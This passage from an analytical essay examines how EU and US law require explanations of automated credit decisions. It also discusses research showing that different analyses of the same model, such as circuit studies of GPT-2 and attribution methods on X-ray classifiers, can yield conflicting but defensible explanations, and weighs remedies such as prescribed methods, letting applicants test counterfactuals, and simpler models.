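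The right in Article 86 applies even when a program didn't decide alone, so it can help someone whose application a loan officer refused on the program's advice. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that the article may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right, so it will probably matter most in cases like the loan applicant's.

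The Act doesn't define "main elements". The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, they will probably read Article 86 much as the Court of Justice read the GDPR. The main elements of our applicant's refusal would then be her income, her credit history and the fact that either could have got her the loan. They would not include whether the program adds up points or checks income first, because that makes no difference to any objection she might raise.

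Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Here the deployer is the bank. A loan officer who sees "refuse" on her screen needs to know that it means the applicant lacks both qualifications, not that the program has predicted the applicant will miss payments. She could learn this from a short manual that doesn't describe the program's steps.

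The authorities get the most detail. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation that lets them assess whether the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimise. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a complete explanation, but "general" is vague. A provider could write "approves anyone with a high income or a long credit history" for both of our lending programs, although they work in different ways. For a large neural network, it is even less clear how much of its inner workings a provider would have to describe.

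Annex IV also covers why the lender considers credit history at all, which the bank's letter can leave unexplained. These provisions don't give the applicant a right to see this documentation. But under the amended Article 77, a national body that enforces anti-discrimination law can get the documentation through the regulator when its work requires it. The body could then investigate whether the lender had a good reason for using a criterion that puts young people at a disadvantage.

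Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 11 and 13, until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form. It did not change the wording of Article 13, Article 86 or Annex IV.

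It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to have applied since August. But the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before December 2027.

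Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if the design later changes significantly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines operators to include deployers. Read literally, this means a bank could keep its present lending program unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since its main purpose, according to the amendment's preamble, is to let providers go on selling existing models. For now, our applicant would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

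### Principal reasons in American credit law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants refused credit by American lenders have been entitled to the specific reasons since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Congress wanted the requirement to discourage discrimination and to help people learn what was wrong with their credit, so that they could correct a mistake or do better next time.

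The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what that factor, such as the age of her car, has to do with repaying a loan. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

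Our lender could therefore comply by writing "income; length of credit history". This letter is true and names both inputs, but it doesn't tell the applicant that either qualification would have been enough. An applicant refused in Vienna could get a more useful letter than one refused in Chicago, at least if the European lender follows the Court's suggestion about changed data.

The commentary is unusually open about the lender's freedom to choose. It describes two acceptable ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest behind are the principal reasons. Suppose that a different lender adds up points, requires 40 and refuses an applicant who has 20:

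| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 10 | 24 | 26 |
| Credit history | 10 | 16 | 30 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 14 points behind on income and 6 behind on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 16 behind on income and 20 behind on history, so history is the main reason. These are feature attributions with different baselines, and both are correct. With only two factors, the lender would probably mention both. With fifty factors and room to list only four, the choice of baseline can determine which ones she hears about. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of either method, although the table shows that the two can give different results.

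The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, has applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender can't choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one. Circulars are guidance and create no new duties, so even if the bureau withdrew these two, lenders would still owe specific and accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B.

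### Who chooses among true explanations

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined this freedom in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They point out that counterfactuals and principal reasons both highlight a few features of a case and leave out the rest. Somebody has to choose those features, and neither the model nor the law fully determines the choice.

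Features in a model don't always correspond to actions a person can take. If a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, she may change jobs to earn more. If the model also uses time in current job, she may be refused again because she has just started a new one. Programmers often decide which change is smallest by measuring how much each feature varies among past applicants, but that doesn't show how hard a change would be for her. The advice is also useful only if the bank is still using the same model when she reapplies.

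A bank could give a loan applicant better advice if it knew more about her circumstances. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here. Explanations are supposed to respect a person's autonomy, but to choose the most helpful one, the bank has to guess what she can and wants to change, or ask her for more personal information than it needed for the loan.

They also argue that this discretion gives decision-makers unchecked power. Suppose our bank sells a credit card for people who want to build up a credit history. It would then have a reason to tell refused applicants about their short histories and say less about their incomes. Every word of the letter could be true, and the applicant, who sees only that letter, would have no way to know that the bank could have written a different one.

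I think this argument is right, and the problem differs from the one researchers face when they find thousands of accounts of the same small network. The bank's possible letters don't contradict each other, so a court can't choose among them by finding out which is true. The laws do set some limits. The Court of Justice requires the bank to reveal which data it used, the American commentary forbids it to leave out a principal reason, and under the House of Lords' test the letter would have to let the applicant judge her prospects. These limits work well for a program with two inputs, but they leave the bank much more choice when a program has hundreds.

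The bank could give up its discretion by telling her every change that would have led to approval. But Barocas and colleagues point out that more useful explanations also reveal more of the model, which companies usually want to keep secret. Our lender's two counterfactuals would reveal almost the entire rule. A bank with a more valuable model would probably object, and in Europe a data protection authority or a court would then have to decide how much of the model the applicant may see.

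## How an explanation duty can be met without a final explanation

A bank can choose among several true explanations when it writes to an applicant it has refused. The company that built the bank's program has a similar choice when it describes the program's "general logic" in the technical file that the AI Act requires. Two competent analysts could examine the same network with the same software, pick different but reasonable settings, and write different descriptions. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Pravin Mahale measured how often that would happen.

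### Two analysts, one network

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task that Wang and colleagues had studied, in which the model has to continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Anyone looking for a circuit behind this behaviour has to choose how to score the network's connections, what to put in place of the ones they remove, how to measure whether the rest still does the task, and how good a result to require. They also choose the wording of the test sentences and a random sample of them. Mahale registered his plan and thresholds before trying 15,840 combinations of these options, all taken from published work.

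In 8,279 of these combinations, no circuit met the required standard. A fixed computer program turned each of the other 7,561 results into a statement for the technical file. The statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in the network's early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, which allows nine different statements. Mahale then calculated the share of pairs that disagreed:

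*F* = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of analyses and *n*ᵢ is the number that produced statement *i*, so the fraction is the share of pairs that agree. The resulting disagreement was 73.2 per cent. Ten analysts would disagree about as much if four wrote one statement, three wrote a second and three wrote a third, since 33 of their 45 pairs would differ.

The commonest statement, with 41.1 per cent of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers and spread it over many components. The next, with 28.5 per cent, placed it in the late layers and in few components. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of where the same network does the same task. Mahale also checked how much disagreement remained when the analysts had more in common:

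| What the analyses share | Pairs that disagree |
| --- | --- |
| The network, the task and the software | 73.2% |
| Also the measure of success | 59.4% |
| Also the size of the circuit, but not the measure of success | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |

Circuit size matters so much because the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. The ten most important connections could lie in the late layers while most of the top ten thousand lie in the early ones, so part of the contradiction might disappear if both files gave the cut-off. But much of it would remain, since among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, between 34 and 58 per cent of same-sized pairs disagreed. The 27.5 per cent figure is lower because it includes almost 2,700 very large circuits, each of which agreed with every other circuit of its size.

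The circuits still contained some information about the network. Random selections of connections disagreed in 42.3 per cent of same-sized pairs, more often than the discovered circuits did. But knowing which test sentences one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right, so the circuits were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

This evidence comes from one task and one small model from 2019, neither of which is used to decide who gets a loan. Mahale planned to repeat the test on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet done so. He also chose the rule that produces the statements. Moving the boundaries between the size classes made little difference (the disagreement stayed between 70 and 77 per cent), but leaving size out of the statement reduced the disagreement to 57 per cent. He did not test statements about what the parts do, such as "some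 heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one". These might vary less than statements about where the parts are, and would be more useful to a regulator.

### Agreement as a test

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether such a statement is fit to go in a technical file. A statement is *filable* at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α,

where π* is the share of defensible analyses that produce the commonest statement. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, at least 80 per cent of the analyses must agree, and in his experiment 41 per cent did. Even the vaguest version he tried, a statement for the affected person with only two possible contents, reached 73 per cent. The company would have to list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, publish the code that writes the statements, and report π*. Regulators could apply the rule without deciding which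 settings are correct.

That makes the rule practical, but it also means a statement can pass without being true. In Mahale's own control, all the random selections with 1,000 connections or more produced the same statement, because a selection that large touches every component of the network. That statement would have passed at any tolerance, although the selections had nothing to do with how the network performs the task. A correct analysis could also fail because it is in the minority. And if the company draws up the list of settings, it can raise π* by adding several near-copies of a setting that suits it. Regulators could prevent this by drawing up the list themselves.

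The rule is therefore better at detecting weak evidence than at confirming good evidence. The two-input lender's program would pass easily, since everyone who reads it can write down the same lending rule. They would agree because anyone can check the statement against the program.

### Prescribing one method

If different settings give different explanations, regulators could prescribe the settings. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) want makers of medical AI to name their attribution method when they seek approval, and to repeat the validation if they change the method. Otherwise a hospital might show doctors a kind of explanation that no regulator has examined.

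Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and used two attribution methods to mark the regions that mattered, before and after a final stage of training. They measured how far the marked regions overlapped, with 1 meaning that they had not moved. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times, to keep changes in accuracy out of the comparison.

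| Network | Overlap according to LayerCAM | Overlap according to Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 has the steadiest explanations according to LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does according to Grad-CAM++. A company that sells InceptionV3 could publish only the LayerCAM results. Regulators could settle which network counts as steadiest by prescribing one method, but that would not show which method better explains what the networks do. Elangovan and Ting therefore want researchers to report results from at least two methods that work on different principles.

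Choosing what to prescribe is also difficult. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scored explanation methods against the Act's provisions and found no single best one. For the technical file, it ruled out several methods that explain only individual decisions, although a refused applicant may want that kind of explanation. Prescribing a method still leaves some discretion, because one method can return several explanations of the same decision, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out. In Mahale's experiment, fixing any one choice other than the measure of success left at least 70 per cent of pairs in disagreement.

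Prescribing a method of explanation works best when several answers are true and people need a common convention. American lenders, for example, may compare an applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and both comparisons are legitimate. A regulator who required one comparison would stop lenders from picking whichever gave the more convenient reason, and the reasons given would still be true. When analysts disagree about which part of a network performs a function, however, a convention would hide the disagreement, and the prescribed answer might be wrong.

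### Reporting all the explanations, or only what they share

A company could instead report every explanation that a reasonable analysis produces, but this is honest only if the explanations answer the same question. The refused applicant's income gets −½ or −1 depending on whom the bank compares her with, and each comparison answers a different question. Reporting "between −½ and −1" would suggest a margin of error, but neither figure is uncertain. When methods answer the same question and still give different results, Sarpong and Commey want the analyst to estimate how much of the difference is calculation error before reporting a disagreement.

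The remaining range would be useful to a regulator. Mahale's results show that analysts place the behaviour at opposite ends of the network, so the regulator could give the company's statement less weight. An applicant is less likely to benefit. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), a study of tools that help people spot misinformation, participants sometimes saw two conflicting explanations. Most leaned towards one, and a few were left unsure.

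Results are more encouraging when people see arguments for the two sides together. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people points for and against a language model's answer. Among those who knew something about the problem but weren't confident of solving it, this produced the most correct judgements and the least trust in wrong answers. A summary of the model's reasoning did worst of the explanations tested. However, the arguments were about whether the answer was right, not competing accounts of how the model had reached it.

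A more cautious company could claim only what all the analyses agree on. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* cites an earlier proposal to rank one input above another only where every good model does so. *GRANITE* divides the input space into regions within which attribution methods agree. For the two-input lender, one such region contains everyone with a short credit history. Income alone decides their applications, so every method gives credit history a share of zero.

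The refused applicant belongs to this group of people with short credit histories, and every method would support the bank in telling her that her income decided the outcome. She would not learn that a long credit history would also have got her the loan, because she is compared only with other people who have short histories. If the bank grouped applicants by income instead, the methods would agree just as firmly that her credit history decided the outcome. What the methods agree on is true within each group, but it depends on how the bank groups its applicants. The methods also tend to agree on less as analysts add more of them, until they agree on little more than that the program used the applicant's data.

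### Letting the applicant test the answer

An applicant may not need the kind of explanation that Mahale's analysts disagreed about. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches explanation methods to the people who can use them. It assigns circuits and sparse autoencoders to developers, and counterfactuals to people affected by a decision, among others. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input, without first agreeing on what the parts of the network are.

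The bank could therefore let her ask the program follow-up questions through a form with her details filled in. She could change her income or her credit history and see the resulting decision. Two attempts would show her that either qualification is enough. Nobody would have to choose a baseline for her, and she could pursue the changes that are realistic for her without telling the bank why.

If the bank let applicants test its model, they could pool their results to reconstruct a valuable model, and some would look for false details that win approval. The bank could limit the number of tests, but thirty yes/no inputs have about a billion possible combinations, so a few tests would let an applicant check only the cases closest to her own. The bank would also have to keep the version it used to refuse her, or she would be testing a different model.

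A bank can cover more cases by giving ranges, such as "any income above £45,000". In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on an AI system significantly more when they saw counterfactuals in this form than with no explanation, while single-value counterfactuals had no clear effect. The advantage disappeared when the researchers hid important features. But relying more on a system is an improvement only if the system is right, and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal has other aims.

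People also have to use the means of checking they are given. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received an AI system's advice, its explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more used the explanations more and the evidence less. One participant who did look at the evidence wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations were small, and a refused applicant has more reason than most people to be suspicious. Even so, a right to test the program will protect more people if consumer organisations and regulators can use it on their behalf.

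### Explanation as a repeated conversation

Several proposals from hermeneutics would change the procedure around an explanation more than its content. Demichelis wants the people affected by a system to help build and audit it, because they may notice mistakes that its makers miss. Their feedback would lead to further rounds of interpretation. *Computational Hermeneutics* similarly calls for tests of generative AI that run over several exchanges, include people, and take account of the cultural setting.

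*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure, for using language models in work such as reading statutes. Before a decision with serious consequences, people and the system would set out several interpretations of the case. They would record the assumptions and values behind each, compare the evidence, choose one, and keep the objections to it on record. A named person would then take responsibility for the decision. Razeghi also wants users to be able to see and challenge the system's "artificial horizon", a written specification of the sources, limits and values it works with.

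Applied to our lender, the procedure would record why a long credit history can make up for a low income, who objected that this is hard on twenty-year-olds, and who approved the rule anyway. No analysis of the program's weights could supply that information. The applicant could use this record in court, and the bank could use it to revise the rule when circumstances change. This is the strongest part of the hermeneutic case, since it gives people a way to pursue the questions that remain after they know exactly what the program does.

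Razeghi offers a conceptual argument and has not tested the procedure. It would take time. A bank with thousands of applications a day could follow it when adopting a rule, but not for every refusal. It could also become a formality. Razeghi warns of "false transparency", in which long explanations and dashboards make a system look open but give people no way to challenge a decision. A long record of everyone's interpretations could have the same effect. *Hermai* (2026), a free software package, uses the hermeneutic circle to relate single predictions to a model's overall behaviour, but doing this automatically does not bring in the people whose objections matter.

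These proposals also need a limit on what consultation can settle, which their theory doesn't provide. *Computational Hermeneutics* deals with poems, pictures and conversation, where several readings can be equally legitimate. But the question of whether the lender would have approved the applicant with a longer credit history has one answer, and consultation should not change it. Demichelis goes too far in the same direction when he writes that people's sense of understanding is the only evidence that they have understood. An applicant's ability to predict what the program would do with other details is better evidence.

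### Requiring simpler models

For some decisions, regulators could follow Rudin's advice and require a model that people can read. Analysts would then have little to disagree about, and the bank could check its letters directly against the model's rule. Rao, working from the mathematics of explanation, similarly proposes stricter limits on error for riskier uses and limits on model complexity for the riskiest.

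Requiring lenders to use readable rules might reduce accuracy, though probably only slightly in credit scoring. It would also in effect forbid them to use large language models or to judge applicants from written text. Several simple rules may predict missed payments equally well but refuse different people, so an applicant could understand her refusal perfectly and still ask why the bank didn't use a rule that would have approved her.

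### When imperfection becomes an excuse

Suzuki and Wang conclude from their theorem that governments should assume, when designing rules, that explanations of AI are never completely faithful. Rao similarly calls a demand for "full explainability" unenforceable unless the rule specifies an acceptable level of error. Suzuki and Wang's assumption is a sensible precaution because a regulator who thinks an explanation may have left something out will also examine the decisions themselves, for example by comparing how often a lender refuses younger and older people with similar repayment records.

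Companies could misuse the premise to defend false explanations. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her postcode, which its program never sees, and answers her complaint by saying that science has shown every explanation to be imperfect. The theorems don't support this reply. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they treat only completely faithful explanations and derive no limit for less faithful ones, so their result can't show how inaccurate a particular explanation has to be. Their result also places no real constraint on explanations of a yes-or-no decision. Rao's test of whether a rule is feasible depends on the length of the shortest explanation with a given error, which nobody can calculate in general.

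The reply is also wrong to treat an incomplete explanation as a false one. "You would have got the loan with a longer credit history" leaves out nearly everything about the program, but it is either true or false, and the bank can find out by running the program once with a longer credit history. Even though there is a general limit on how well short explanations can match a whole model, the bank can still check each sentence of a letter before sending it.

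An average error rate is a weaker safeguard than a check of each case. If a simplified model matched the real one for 97 per cent of applicants, a bank that used it to explain 100,000 decisions would send about 3,000 explanations based on the wrong outcome. The bank could detect all of these by comparing the two models' outputs before sending the explanations, though a match wouldn't prove that the reasons were right. Rules that require a stated error rate should also require a check of each case where possible.

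Regulators would have to define that check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a general demand for accurate explanations is incomplete until someone specifies what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test the claim, and how to combine the results. All three are easy to specify for the refused applicant. The claim is that either qualification would have been enough, the comparisons are two altered applications, and the letter passes only if the program approves both.

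For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, a bank may be unable to find any short statement that is both true and useful to a loan applicant. It would then have to show what it tried and where the statements failed, because a theorem about models in general can't establish that no such statement exists for this one. If there really is none, the bank can still use a simpler model or give the case to a loan officer who decides it afresh and can state their own reasons.
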